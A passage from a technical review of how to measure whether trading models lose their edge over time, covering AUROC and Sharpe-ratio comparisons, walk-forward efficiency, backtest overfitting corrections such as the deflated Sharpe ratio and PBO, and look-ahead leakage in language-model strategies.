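Share of edge kept = (later AUROC − 0.5) / (holdout AUROC − 0.5)

which gives 0.03/0.06, or 50%. Khanna and colleagues' price-and-volume model kept 0.07/0.32, or 22%, on Apple.

The share of the edge kept also tracks profit better. For a trader who bets once a day on moves of 1%, an AUROC of 0.56 corresponds to a Sharpe ratio of 1.35 before costs, and an AUROC of 0.53 corresponds to 0.67. A cost of 0.05% a trade lowers those Sharpe ratios to 0.56 and −0.12, so a trader who keeps half the edge loses money.

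The ratio becomes useless when the first score is close to chance. By this measure, a model that goes from 0.505 to 0.515 has kept 300% of its edge. Noise is a problem even when the first score is further from chance. With 500 days in each period, the difference between two AUROCs has a standard error of about 0.037, so a fall of 0.03 could easily be luck. For a fall of that size to be two standard errors from zero, a builder would need nearly twelve years of daily data in each period, or considerably less if the model scores hundreds of stocks a day.

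Some prediction scores hide the drop. Khanna and colleagues also report the fall in F1. On Apple, the model based only on news text had the smallest fall of the five they tested, from 0.67 to 0.61. But that model called every day an up day and had no skill in either period, with an AUROC of 0.50 before and 0.43 after.

### The Sharpe difference and walk-forward efficiency

The same subtraction works for profit:

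Sharpe difference = Sharpe ratio in the earlier period − Sharpe ratio in the later period

The Sharpe ratio depends on costs, position sizes and the size of price moves, so it can change a lot while the forecasts stay about as good as before. The F1 score of Le Grice's hybrid stock picker stayed between 0.354 and 0.356 from 2022 to 2025, while its Sharpe ratio ranged from 0.08 to 2.44.

In Khanna and colleagues' results, how a model ranks depends heavily on the measure. They propose a model that looks up past days with similar news and economic conditions, and they say it has the smallest fall in both F1 and Sharpe ratio. Their figures support this only for the Sharpe ratio on Apple, which fell by 0.60 (from 1.55 to 0.95), compared with 3.57 for the price-and-volume model. The proposed model's F1 on Apple fell by 0.24, the most of the five models. On Exxon its Sharpe ratio fell by 0.94, also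 the most, while three of the other models improved. The Exxon figures deserve little weight, though, because those three models each have a positive Sharpe ratio and a profit factor (total gains divided by total losses) below 1, which can't both be true of the same returns.

The way Sharpe ratios are annualised can also create an apparent drop. Lo (2002), in *The Statistics of Sharpe Ratios*, showed that multiplying a monthly ratio by √12 is right only in special circumstances, usually when returns are uncorrelated from month to month. If each month's return has a correlation of 0.2 with the last, this shortcut overstates the annual ratio by about 20%. If a strategy's true annual ratio is 1.0 in both periods but its returns have this correlation only in the first, its ratio would appear to fall from 1.2 to 1.0.

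Traders often prefer a ratio, called walk-forward efficiency:

Walk-forward efficiency = out-of-sample Sharpe ratio / in-sample Sharpe ratio

quantammsim's *Robustness Features*, a guide to a library for simulating trading strategies, gives the rule of thumb that values above 0.5 suggest robustness and values near 1 are ideal. The measure is easy to compare across strategies with different Sharpe ratios, and it works tolerably well when the in-sample ratio is large and the test is long.

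Efficiency is misleading when the in-sample Sharpe ratio is near zero or negative. Le Grice's hybrid had an average Sharpe ratio of 0.54 over the three years used to choose it and 2.44 in the test year, so its efficiency is about 4.5. Measured against 2023 alone, its weakest year, it is about 30. Logistic regression is a worse case because it lost money in all three tuning years, with an average Sharpe ratio of −0.86, and again in the test year, with −0.63. Its efficiency is still 0.74, which passes the rule of thumb, because dividing one negative number by another gives a positive one. Anyone who reports the efficiency should therefore report both Sharpe ratios.

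### The worst regime

An average over several regimes can conceal a disaster in one of them. The remedy is to report the lowest score:

Worst-regime score = the minimum, over all regimes, of the score within each regime

Le Grice built a version of this into the choice of settings. A setting that exactly met the targets for return, Sharpe ratio and largest fall had a base score of 0.6, from which Le Grice subtracted penalties that depended on the worst year. The penalty for a losing year was 1.5 × (loss/15%)², so a loss of 9.5% in any one year cancelled the 0.6. A loss of more than 20% subtracted a further 10 points, which in effect ruled the setting out.

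It is hard to tell how much this helped, because Le Grice's six models rank in the same order by their worst tuning year as by their average Sharpe ratio over the three years. XGBoost comes first and logistic regression last. The worst-regime score therefore added no information here about which model to prefer.

The measure also depends heavily on how finely the analyst divides the data. Deep and colleagues report a Sharpe ratio of −0.21 for their strategy in 2015–2019 and 1.01 in 2020–2024, so the worst regime has a ratio of −0.21. Among the shorter periods they also report, the worst ratio is −3.30, for the two quarters of the COVID crash. The strategy lost an average of only 0.15% a quarter in that period, but a Sharpe ratio calculated from two quarterly returns can take almost any value.

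Luck alone lowers the worst-regime score when the same data is split into more regimes. Suppose a strategy has a constant true Sharpe ratio of 1.0, and an analyst has ten years of its returns. If the analyst splits them into two five-year regimes, the worse one will have a measured Sharpe ratio of about 0.75 on average. With five two-year regimes, the worst will average about 0.2, and with ten one-year regimes, about −0.5. Worst-regime scores are therefore comparable between models only if the regimes are the same, and the analyst should fix the regimes before looking at the results.

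### Effective robustness

A model may do better than others in the later period because it loses less performance when the market changes, or only because it was better to begin with. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) developed a way to separate these two explanations in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*. They tested 204 image classifiers on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs, and on other sets collected differently. In their example, one model falls from 80% accuracy to 75%, and another falls from 90% to 76%. The second is more accurate on the new photographs, but it lost 14 percentage points while the first lost 5.

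They began by plotting the two accuracies of 78 ordinary models against each other. The points lay close to a line (after a transformation that stretches the scale near 0% and 100%), so accuracy on the standard photographs predicted accuracy on the new ones. If β(*x*) is the line's prediction for a model with standard accuracy *x*, then

Effective robustness = accuracy under shift − β(standard accuracy)

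An ordinary model scores about zero. A positive score means the model does better under shift than its standard accuracy would predict. Most techniques meant to add robustness had little or no effect on this score. Training on much larger and more varied data sometimes helped, but the models that were most accurate on the new photographs gained only one or two percentage points.

An analyst could apply this to trading by plotting the later AUROC of many models against their holdout AUROC. Suppose ordinary models keep half of their AUROC above 0.5, so that β(*x*) = 0.5 + 0.5(*x* − 0.5). A model that falls from 0.58 to 0.535 then has an effective robustness of −0.005, because the line gives 0.54. A model that falls from 0.54 to 0.53 has an effective robustness of +0.01, although its later AUROC is lower than the first model's.

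A trader would still prefer the model that scored 0.535. Taori and colleagues therefore also compute relative robustness, which is a modified model's accuracy under shift minus the original model's. Some image models trained to resist deliberate tampering had an effective robustness of 6.7 points on video frames but a relative robustness of −8.5 points, so their accuracy on those frames held up better than expected but was lower than that of the original models.

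This method is hard to apply to markets. Taori and colleagues chose photographs whose labels people had checked, so a perfect classifier would lose no accuracy under the shift. In a market, even the best possible forecaster may do worse in the later period. The line is also much harder to fit, since trading models' AUROCs mostly lie between 0.50 and 0.56 and each has an error of about 0.02. One later period covers only one shift, so a line fitted to 2022 may be wrong for 2023. Comparing a model with a reference model on the same days still works in markets.

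### Damage in calm and stressed markets

Another approach is to disturb the inputs by the same amount in two regimes and compare how much the model's performance falls in each. Baviskar (2025), in *Conditional Adversarial Fragility in Financial Machine Learning under Macroeconomic Stress*, did this with models that predict whether borrowers will default on loans from Lending Club, an online lender. The calm group contained loans from days when the VIX was below 15, the stressed group contained loans from days when it was above 20, and Baviskar dropped the rest. Each group had its own model, made up of decision trees, and its own test set of 2,000 loans.

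Baviskar then altered the test inputs slightly, moving each feature by at most 0.1 in whichever direction hurt the model most. The comparison is

Risk amplification factor = AUROC lost in stress / AUROC lost in calm

Both models had an AUROC of 1.0000 on the original data. After the attack, it fell by 0.0446 to 0.9554 in the calm group and by 0.0877 to 0.9123 in the stressed group, so the drop was 1.97 times as large in the stressed group. With 2,000 loans in each test, sampling error alone means this ratio could be anywhere from about 1.3 to 3.

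Baviskar reads this as evidence that models are more fragile in stressed markets. The design supports a narrower conclusion, because each regime has its own model. The ratio may reflect a difference between two sets of trees and not between two states of the market. Other measures of damage from the same experiment also give a different answer:

| Measure of damage | Calm | Stress | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
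| Fall in AUROC | 0.0446 | 0.0877 | 1.97 |
| Fall in accuracy | 0.4045 | 0.3815 | 0.94 |
| Rise in missed defaults, flagging the riskiest half of loans | 1.4 points | 4.1 points | 2.93 |
| Rise in missed defaults, flagging the riskiest tenth | 4.3 points | 4.1 points | 0.95 |
| Rise in expected loss per loan | $334 | $320 | 0.96 |

The perfect starting scores are also suspect, because nobody predicts loan defaults perfectly from what is known when the loan is made. Some of the inputs probably contain the outcome. Baviskar treats the scores as a clean baseline and attributes them to features that separate the two classes unusually well.

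An analyst could still apply the idea to trading models by adding the same random noise to one model's inputs on calm and volatile days and comparing how far its AUROC falls. This would test sensitivity to bad inputs, not to a change in how the market behaves. The attack also differs from ordinary market noise because Baviskar chose each change to do the most harm.

### How much of a fall is noise

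A Sharpe ratio is usually a poor estimate. Lo derived its standard error under several assumptions about returns. If returns are independent and normally distributed, the standard error is √((1 + *s*²/2)/*n*), where *s* is the ratio per period and *n* is the number of periods. For daily returns *s* is very small, so the standard error of the annualised ratio is close to one divided by the square root of the number of years. It is about 1.0 after one year, 0.71 after two and 0.45 after five.

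If a strategy's Sharpe ratio falls from 1.5 over five years of backtest to 0.5 over two years of trading, the drop is not statistically significant at the usual threshold, a *t*-statistic of 2. The variances of the two estimates, 0.2 and 0.5, add up to 0.7, so the standard error of the difference is about 0.84, and the drop of 1.0 has a *t*-statistic of about 1.2. The variance from the backtest stays at 0.2 however long trading continues, so the trading record would have to last 20 years for a drop of this size to reach the threshold.

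Confirming skill is just as slow. A strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 0.6 needs about eleven years to reach an expected *t* of 2, and even then it will miss that threshold about half the time. Reaching the threshold with 80% probability takes about 22 years. López de Prado and colleagues list ignoring test power and minimum sample length among five common errors in using the Sharpe ratio.

Even a century of data may not be enough to distinguish a factor's Sharpe ratio from zero. The slide deck *Performance Estimation with the Sharpe Ratio* uses daily US data that begin in 1926. The stock market as a whole has a Sharpe ratio of 0.64 with a standard error of 0.10. The return of small companies over large ones, a well-known factor, has a ratio of 0.14 and a *t*-statistic of only 1.4.

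The simple formula assumes normally distributed returns and often understates the standard error. Strategies that make many small gains and a few large losses have negatively skewed returns, which increase the standard error. For a strategy with an annual Sharpe ratio of 1.5, monthly returns with a skewness of −2 and a kurtosis of 10 (compared with 0 and 3 for a normal distribution) make the standard error about 45% larger than the simple formula gives. Volatile days also cluster together. López de Prado, Porcu and colleagues (2026), in *Signal-to-Noise Ratio Inference under Volatility Clustering and Heavy Tails*, derive a formula that allows for this in a standard model of changing volatility.

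By these standards, the fall of 3.57 that Khanna and colleagues report for Apple is distinguishable from zero, at about three and a half standard errors, whatever caused it. The same model's fall of 0.60 on Exxon is not. In Deep and colleagues' study, the gap between returns in volatile and calm years has a *p*-value of 0.12.

Comparing two strategies over the same days is more precise than measuring either one alone, because they share most of the random variation in their returns. If their returns have a correlation of 0.9, the difference between their Sharpe ratios over two years has a standard error of about 0.32, compared with 0.71 for either ratio alone. A builder who wants to know whether a model has become outdated may therefore learn more by comparing it with a newly trained model over the same days than by comparing it with its own past results.

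Machine learning adds a further error because the usual formulas treat the portfolio's returns as given, even though a model trained on limited data chose the portfolio and different training data would have led to a different one. In *Sharpe Ratio Inference after Machine Learning*, Barendse and Cheng (2026) study how precisely one can estimate the Sharpe ratio a trading rule would have if its forecasts equalled the true expected returns given the inputs. They prove, for a simple case, that the usual estimate is off by an amount proportional to the forecasting error. Their corrected estimate subtracts a term calculated from the forecast errors and how strongly the portfolio's weights respond to the forecasts. The remaining bias is proportional to the square of the forecasting error, so an error of 0.1 leaves a bias on the order of 0.01.

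In the simulations, a small neural network forecast the returns of up to 500 stocks, and the forecasts determined how much of the whole market the strategy held. A test that should wrongly reject the true Sharpe ratio 5% of the time did so 34% to 54% of the time with 500 stocks, and 7% to 11% of the time with 50. Adding stocks raised the false rejection rate because it averaged away the noise in individual returns but not the network's error about the market as a whole. With the correction, the rate stayed between 4.5% and 7.4%.

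Barendse and Cheng forecast US stock returns from 1987 to 2021 with nine methods and used each to time the S&P 500. All nine had a Sharpe ratio above zero by the usual test, and six did by the corrected test. For a neural network with two hidden layers, the correction lowered the ratio only from 0.492 to 0.487 while raising its standard error from 0.196 to 0.273, which cut the *t*-statistic from 2.50 to 1.78. But the correction raised the *t*-statistic of a simple linear regression from 2.55 to 3.59, and it left the Sharpe ratio of the best long-short portfolio at about 2.2.

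Their method evaluates the inputs and the trading rule. The ordinary error of a frozen model's returns is enough to test whether that model earned less than before, but concluding that the inputs have lost predictive value also requires accounting for the error from training. Their theory assumes one stable relationship between inputs and expected returns, so it doesn't cover a regime shift within the sample.

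### What an average hides

Graziano (2026), in *From Cointegration to Out-of-Sample Failure*, studied a strategy that trades the shares of PepsiCo and Coca-Cola against each other. Over 2013–2018, the two prices tended to return to a stable relationship, with about half of any gap closing in 32 trading days. When the gap is unusually wide, the strategy buys the cheap share and shorts the expensive one, then closes the position when the gap has narrowed.

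Graziano chose the entry and exit points that gave the best Sharpe ratio over 2018–2023 after costs. The result was 0.67, with nine trades and a profit of $16,941 on $100,000. In a walk-forward test inside the same window, each of three rounds chose the points on two years of data and traded the next year:

| Test year | Trades | Profit | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 12 | $13,794 | 2.14 |
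| 2021 | 1 | −$391 | −0.07 |
| 2022 | 1 | −$2,796 | −0.50 |
| Combined | 14 | $10,607 | 0.64 |

Dividing 0.64 by the 0.67 from the full window gives a nearly perfect walk-forward efficiency of 0.96, but all the profit came from 2020, when the COVID crash pushed the two prices apart and they snapped back. The other two years each lost money on a single trade, so their ratios are very unreliable. Even the combined figure is only about 1.1 standard errors above zero.

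Graziano also repeated the original optimisation without February to April 2020. The Sharpe ratio fell from 0.67 to 0.28 and the profit fell to $5,759, which suggests that most of the backtest's success came from one brief regime. The deflated Sharpe ratio, which adjusts for the 901 combinations of entry and exit points tried, was 0.42, which is no evidence of skill.

From 2023 onwards the strategy made one trade, which never reached its exit point, and lost $28,131. The Sharpe ratio was −1.19, which Graziano rightly calls meaningless for a single trade. The prices are stronger evidence that something had changed. Over 2013–2018, a 1% rise in Coca-Cola had gone with a 1.66% rise in PepsiCo. In the later data, Graziano estimated that it went with a 0.24% fall, and a statistical test no longer found that the two prices returned to a common path (*p* = 0.12). The strategy still lost money when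 the estimated relationship was updated over time, about $27,000 with one method and $33,000 with another.

The average of 0.64 would have been less misleading if reported with the number of trades, the score for each year and the result without the best year. These take almost no extra work to report.

### The measures side by side

| Measure | What it detects | What it confuses | Data needed |
|---|---|---|---|
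| In-sample score minus holdout score | Overfitting | Leakage into the holdout hides it | A holdout from the training era that played no part in choosing the model |
| Holdout score minus later score | Shift | Shift with a lucky holdout, or with a market that is harder to predict | The same holdout, plus a later period; ideally a fresh model trained on later data |
| AUROC difference | Loss of ranking skill | A robust model with a weak one that had little to lose | Several years of daily labels, or many assets per day |
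| Share of above-chance AUROC kept | Loss of edge relative to its starting size | Noise with change when the first AUROC is near 0.5 | As above, with a clearly positive starting edge |
| Sharpe difference | Loss of profit after costs and risk | Worse forecasts with changes in costs, volatility or bet size | Often a decade or more in each period |
| Walk-forward efficiency | Share of backtested performance that survives | Failure with success when the in-sample ratio is near zero or negative | A large in-sample Sharpe ratio and many test periods with many trades |
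| Worst-regime score | Failure that an average conceals | A bad regime with a short or unlucky one | Regimes fixed in advance, each several years long |
| Effective robustness | Better performance under shift than earlier skill predicts | Robustness with noise in the fitted line | Dozens of models scored on the same two periods |
| Regime-conditional damage ratio | Greater sensitivity to bad inputs in one regime | Regimes with models, if each regime has its own | One model, the same disturbance, and large samples from both regimes |

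## First explanation: the edge came from search or leakage

When a researcher tests many trading rules on the same history and keeps the best one, part of its profit is luck. That luck does not carry over to new data, so the rule does worse later even if the market has not changed. David Bailey, Marcos López de Prado, Campbell Harvey and Yan Liu, who study statistical testing in finance, argue that this accounts for many failed strategies. A false edge can also come from leakage, where information from the future reaches the model and the backtest shows profits that no trader could have earned.

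### The best of many worthless strategies

If a researcher tests *N* strategies that all have a true Sharpe ratio of zero, their measured ratios differ only by sampling error. After one year the measured ratios are roughly draws from a standard normal distribution, and after four years their spread is half as wide.

One draw falls below a level *x* with probability Φ(*x*). If the strategies are independent, all *N* fall below *x* with probability Φ(*x*)ᴺ. For 100 strategies and one year of data, that probability is 50% at *x* = 2.46, so the best strategy has an even chance of showing a Sharpe ratio above 2.46.

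The average of the best is a little higher. For large *N*, the best draw approximately follows a Gumbel distribution, a curve with a long right tail. It peaks at *a* = Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/*N*), the level that one draw in *N* exceeds. Its width *b* is the distance from *a* to the level that one draw in *N* × 2.718 exceeds. The mean of a Gumbel distribution is *a* + γ*b*, where γ is about 0.577. If *s* is the dispersion, meaning the standard deviation of the Sharpe ratios across trials, this gives

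Expected best Sharpe ratio = *s* × [(1 − γ) Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/*N*) + γ Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/(*Ne*))]

With 100 trials, *a* is 2.33 and *b* is 0.35, so the bracket comes to 2.53. A dispersion of 0.5 then gives an expected best ratio of 1.27. *Deflated Sharpe Ratio* (2018), a blog post with code, checks the formula by simulating 10,000 batches of 100 worthless strategies. At a dispersion of 1, the best ratio in each batch averaged 2.50, compared with 2.53 from the formula.

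| Independent trials | Expected best, one year of data | Expected best, four years | Years needed to bring it down to 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.57 | 0.79 | 2.5 |
| 45 | 2.24 | 1.12 | 5.0 |
| 100 | 2.53 | 1.27 | 6.4 |
| 1,000 | 3.26 | 1.63 | 10.6 |
| 10,000 | 3.86 | 1.93 | 14.9 |

The last column is the "minimum backtest length" that Bailey, Borwein and colleagues proposed in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism* (2014). They warn against trying more than 45 independent versions of a strategy on five years of data.

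They also searched for the best monthly trading rule in 1,000 days of random prices, which contain no real pattern. They varied the day of entry, the holding period, the stop-loss and whether to buy or sell short. The best of 8,800 combinations had a Sharpe ratio of 1.27, and by a test that did not account for the search, the chance that the true ratio was below zero was under 1%. Bailey and colleagues say of such rules that "the effect was never there", although an owner whose rule fails may blame other traders for copying it. *Backtest overfitting in financial markets* (Bailey, Borwein and colleagues, 2016) similarly reports a rule with a ratio of 1.59 on one stretch of random prices and −0.18 on the next.

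On random data, the strategy that did best in the search has an expected Sharpe ratio of zero on later data. The expected ratio can be negative if gains tend to reverse, which is not true of every strategy. In another simulation from *Pseudo-Mathematics*, each strategy's cumulative profit drifted back towards its long-run level, closing half of any gap in about 138 steps, and the strategies that did best in the first half did worst in the second.

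### Correcting a Sharpe ratio for the search

Harvey and Liu propose reducing the winning strategy's Sharpe ratio, and *Avoiding Backtesting Overfitting by Covariance-Penalties* (2019) outlines their method. The researcher multiplies the ratio by the square root of the number of years to get a *t*-statistic, finds its *p*-value, raises the *p*-value to allow for the number of tests, and converts the result back into a Sharpe ratio. The crudest adjustment, Bonferroni's, multiplies the *p*-value by the number of tests.

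With 20 tests on ten years of data, Bonferroni's adjustment cuts a Sharpe ratio of 1.5 to 1.30, 1.0 to 0.68, 0.75 to 0.29, and 0.5 to zero. According to *Backtesting Trading Strategies with GAN To Avoid Overfitting* (2022), Harvey and Liu also found that high ratios need a small cut and low ratios a large one. Cutting every backtest by the same percentage would therefore reduce strong results too much and weak ones too little.

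The deflated Sharpe ratio, which Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, introduced, keeps the measured ratio and raises the bar instead. It builds on the probabilistic Sharpe ratio (PSR), which compares a measured ratio SR with any benchmark SR*:

PSR(SR*) = Φ( (SR − SR*) × √(*T* − 1) / √(1 − skewness × SR + (kurtosis − 1)/4 × SR²) )

*T* is the number of returns, and both ratios are per period, not annualised. The expression inside Φ is the number of standard errors between the observed Sharpe ratio and the benchmark. A longer record makes the standard error smaller, while negative skewness and high kurtosis make it larger. The deflated Sharpe ratio is the PSR with the benchmark set to the highest Sharpe ratio expected from *N* trials with no real edge. Researchers usually require it to reach 0.95.

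The 2018 blog post gives the example of a strategy with an annual Sharpe ratio of 2.5 over 1,250 trading days, a skewness of −3 and a kurtosis of 10. It was the best of 100 trials whose annual ratios had a variance of 0.5, or a standard deviation of 0.71. The annual benchmark is 0.71 × 2.53, or about 1.79. Dividing both ratios by √252 gives daily values of 0.157 and 0.113. Their difference times √1,249 is 1.58, and dividing that by the denominator, 1.24, puts the strategy 1.28 standard errors above the benchmark, for a deflated ratio of 0.90. Against a benchmark of zero, the same strategy would be 4.5 standard errors above it.

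The 0.90 comes from a significance test against a benchmark Sharpe ratio of 1.79. If the strategy's true ratio were exactly 1.79, a record of this length would show a ratio below 2.5 about 90% of the time. The blog post misreads this as a 90% chance that the true ratio is positive. That chance also depends on how often such searches find real edges, which the formula leaves out.

### The probability of backtest overfitting

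In *The Probability of Backtest Overfitting* (2014), Bailey, Borwein and colleagues ask how often the strategy that performs best in-sample ranks in the bottom half out-of-sample. They object to a single holdout because it ignores the number of trials, and a researcher who tests enough versions will find one that does well on both the in-sample data and the holdout. A single holdout is also noisy, and most researchers already know roughly what markets did during it.

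Their estimate comes from a procedure called combinatorially symmetric cross-validation, or CSCV:

1. Put the returns of all *N* strategies in a table, with a column for each strategy and a row for each day.
2. Cut the rows into an even number of consecutive blocks, for example 16.
3. Use half of the blocks to choose a strategy and the other half to test it. Sixteen blocks allow 12,870 such splits.
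4. For each split, find the strategy with the best Sharpe ratio on the first half and its rank among all *N* on the other half. Divide the rank by *N* + 1 to get a relative rank ω, which is near 1 for the best strategy and near 0 for the worst.
5. Compute λ = ln(ω/(1 − ω)), which is negative when the winner falls below the median. The probability of backtest overfitting (PBO) is the share of splits in which λ is zero or less.

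Suppose rule A returned 8%, 6%, 4% and 2% in four consecutive blocks, while rule B returned 2%, 2%, 2% and 5%. There are six ways to select a rule on two blocks and test it on the other two. If we select on blocks 1 and 2, we pick A, whose returns add up to 14% against B's 4%, but A then loses to B on blocks 3 and 4, 6% to 7%. If we select on blocks 3 and 4, we pick B, which then loses to A on blocks 1 and 2, 4% to 14%. In the other four splits, A wins both halves. The selected rule therefore loses the test in two of six splits, so the probability of backtest overfitting (PBO) is 33%.

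Worthless strategies should give a PBO of about 50%, because the winner's later rank is random. Calculating PBO doesn't require a formula for the distribution of returns or a count of independent trials, but it does require the full returns of every strategy tried, including the abandoned ones. PBO measures only rank, so it can be low even when every strategy loses money.

### What happened to 888 real strategies

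Quantopian ran a website where users wrote and backtested trading programs. Wiecki, its lead data scientist, and three colleagues studied how these programs performed after users stopped editing them. The company could not read the code but knew when a user had last changed it, so it could rerun each program on later data. They kept 888 programs with at least six months of later data.

The in-sample Sharpe ratio explained about 2% of the variation in the out-of-sample ratio (*R*² = 0.02). *In-sample vs. Out-of-sample Performance of 888 Trading Strategies*, LeCompte's summary of the team's 2016 paper, gives a range of 1–2% across performance measures. In-sample annual returns had a slightly negative correlation with later returns. Volatility was much more stable, with an *R*² of 0.67.

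The *R*² of 2% is weaker evidence of overfitting than it looks. The later period ran only from June 2015 to February 2016, and a Sharpe ratio measured over eight months has a standard error of about 1.2. If the strategies' true ratios had a standard deviation of 0.5 and nobody had overfitted anything, sampling error alone would limit the *R*² to about 8%.

Better evidence is that the gap between in-sample and out-of-sample results was larger for users who had run more days of backtests. Selection would hurt heavily tested strategies more than lightly tested ones, but a change in the market would not obviously do so. Wiecki's team also trained a model on 58 features of each backtest, including the amount of testing. On strategies held out of its training, the model explained 17% of the variation in later Sharpe ratios. The ten strategies it ranked highest had a combined Sharpe ratio of 1.8,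 compared with 0.7 for the ten with the best backtests. The team tried many kinds of model on the same data, so some of this gain may come from selection.

Even a small search inflates results. Sheppert (2026), in *The GT-Score*, tuned three standard trading rules on 50 large US stocks, trying 25 random settings each time. The settings chosen for profit returned an average of 101% over four years of training and 19% over the next two. Sheppert reports that the rules kept 19% of their return, but this compares periods of different lengths. The annual return fell from about 19% to about 9%, so the rules kept nearly half. Sheppert's own scoring formula, which rewards steady gains, doubled the share kept because it picked settings with lower training returns (51%), while later returns stayed about the same.

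### A search that records every trial

Researchers who use language models to invent strategies can run hundreds of backtests without keeping count. Gençay (2026), in *What survives honest evaluation?*, built a system that counts them automatically. The language model GPT-4.1 assembled strategies from a fixed menu of features. The program tested each one, with trading costs, on 453 large US stocks from 2017 to 2021 and recorded the result. Gençay tested the winner on 2022–2025 only after the search was over.

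The record listed 102 trials. The best strategy traded against recent price moves, taking trading volume into account, and had a Sharpe ratio of 1.69. The best trial would be expected to reach 1.21 by luck alone. The gap of 0.48, times the square root of five years, is 1.07 standard errors, which gives a deflated Sharpe ratio of 0.86. From 2022 to 2025 the strategy had a Sharpe ratio of 0.18 and returned 4.7%, while holding all the stocks in equal amounts returned 40.8%.

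| Strategy | Sharpe ratio, 2017–2021 | Deflated Sharpe ratio | Sharpe ratio, 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best found by GPT-4.1 | 1.69 | 0.86 | 0.18 |
| Best found by Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.44 | 0.18 | −0.33 |
| Holding all stocks equally | 1.15 | 0.99 | 0.60 |
| Planted leak | 34.7 | 1.00 | 51.5 |

Selection can account for most of the 1.51 drop in GPT-4.1's Sharpe ratio. A strategy with no real edge, picked because it had the best result, would be expected to show a Sharpe ratio of 1.21 in the first period and zero in the second. The remaining 0.30 is well within the sampling error of a four-year Sharpe ratio, about 0.5.

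The PBO of this search was 0.01. The winner kept its high rank in nearly every split of the 2017–2021 data because most of the other candidates lost money. In a separate search over 39 exchange-traded funds, the PBO was 0.80, and the best strategy's ratio fell from 0.37 in 2007–2016 to −0.23 in 2017–2025. The two measures can therefore give conflicting results for the same search, and a researcher who reports only one can choose the more flattering.

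Gençay also ran a smaller search of 18 trials five times. All five winners made money from 2022 to 2025, with Sharpe ratios between 0.59 and 0.70, but none passed the test because their deflated Sharpe ratios were 0.15 to 0.29. Three winners were nearly identical, so these were fewer than five independent successes. The winners' Sharpe ratios were also about the same as the stock market's over those years.

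### Leakage passes the statistical tests

The planted leak in the table was a feature containing the next day's return. Gençay put it into a strategy by hand because it was not on the menu offered to the language model. The strategy passed both the deflated Sharpe test and the PBO test. Both check whether a good result could be the luckiest of many honest ones, and luck cannot explain a Sharpe ratio of 35. The later period did not expose the leak either, because the strategy used the same faulty feature in the 2022–2025 test.

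Gençay deliberately chose an extreme case, and a Sharpe ratio of 35 would make any trader suspicious. A subtle leak that lifts the ratio from 0.3 to 1.5 would look like an ordinary discovery. The shuffled validation that produced a correlation of 0.32 on Li's pure noise is a leak of this sort. The defence is to control what data the program can access at each date. Telling a language model to avoid future information is a weak safeguard if the software still gives it access to that information.

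### Language models that have read the test period

A language model can leak future information through its training data. Suppose a researcher asks a model trained on text up to 2023 whether a company's news from March 2019 is good for its shares. The training text probably included articles on what the shares did in April. Dating the inputs correctly does not remove this leak, because the model has already learned from later text. The backtest then looks good up to the training cutoff and worse afterwards, much as if the market had changed.

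*Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) tests for this in a model's forecasts of companies' capital spending, made from transcripts. It scores each company and quarter by how likely the model is to have memorized the outcome. Before the training cutoff, the forecasts predicted spending better where that score was high. After the cutoff, this boost was no longer statistically significant (*t* = 1.35), but the forecasts still had some predictive power (*t* = 3.44). So the model had been using both memory and real information in the transcripts. However, the evidence that the boost vanished is thin, because the memory scores after the cutoff were all nearly zero, which left almost no variation to test.

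Another approach is to train models only on text written before a fixed date. *DatedGPT* (2026) describes a series of such models with different cutoffs, each trained from scratch on about 100 billion tokens (word fragments). To check the cutoffs, the researchers measure how poorly each model predicts text from different years, and the error rises steadily after the cutoff. They report that look-ahead inflates how well models appear to predict stock returns. Comparing models with different cutoffs on the same dates keeps market conditions the same, which comparing one model before and after its cutoff does not.

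Models' memory of past data does not explain every good result. In *Do Sell-side Analyst Reports Have Investment Value?* (2025), a strategy based on language models' reading of analysts' reports did better after the models' training cutoffs than over the full sample. The paper gives those cutoffs as April and June 2024 and appeared in February 2025, so the test after the cutoffs covered less than a year. The profit did not collapse immediately, but the period was too short to measure it.

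In the broadest check on published claims, Li, Kim, Cucuringu and Ma (2025) retested language-model strategies for timing the market over two decades and more than 100 stocks and funds. Gençay reports that the strategies' advantages shrank substantially, and that the researchers blame look-ahead, the omission of failed companies and repeated testing on the same data. Most of those two decades came before the models' cutoffs, so the models' memory of that period should have helped the strategies in the longer test. They did worse, which suggests that the original studies' narrow choice of stocks and dates mattered more.

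### How many trials were there?

All of these corrections depend on how many versions a researcher tried, which outsiders rarely know. *Pseudo-Mathematics* criticizes authors for almost never reporting it. Even a careful researcher may not know what to count, because looking at a chart before choosing a rule uses the data, and so does reading a paper based on the same data.

When the number of trials is large, a rough count is enough for the formula, because going from 100 trials to 1,000 raises the expected best by only 29%. It matters more whether there was one trial or dozens, and a reader can often guess which.

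Counting every measurement as a trial can make a test impossible to pass. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026) deflates its strategies' Sharpe ratios for 545 trials, most of which were measurements such as forecast correlations rather than trading strategies. With only 139 days of test data, the benchmark was a daily Sharpe ratio of 0.26, or about 4.1 annualized. The count later grew to 1,620 trials, which raises the annualized benchmark to about 4.6.

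Trials also overlap. A rule that buys on the 11th trading day of the month has almost the same returns as one that buys on the 12th, so testing both is hardly more than one trial. The effect of overlap shows in the random-price experiment, where the best of the 8,800 rules reached 1.27, while 8,800 independent trials on four years of data would have had an expected best of about 1.9.

*Can a search hold its own bar?* (Gençay, 2026), a follow-up study, measured how much trials overlapped in new searches by language models. About 100 trials amounted to only 6 to 8 independent streams of returns by one method and 10 to 32 by another. *Pseudo-Mathematics* recommends this kind of statistical reduction to find the number of independent trials, and *Equity Strategy Backtesting* (2026) uses an effective number of trials in its robustness grade. *Systematic Asset Allocation using Flexible Views for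 South African Markets* (2019) groups similar trials into clusters, then uses the number of clusters and the spread between them.

The choice can reverse a verdict. The benchmark of 1.21 in Gençay's 102-trial search implies a dispersion of about 0.48. If those trials were worth only seven independent ones with the same dispersion, the benchmark would drop to 0.66 and the deflated Sharpe ratio would rise from 0.86 to 0.99. The strategy would have passed easily, then earned 0.18. (Grouping similar trials usually changes the dispersion too, so the real figure could be lower.)

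### Real edges that fail the test

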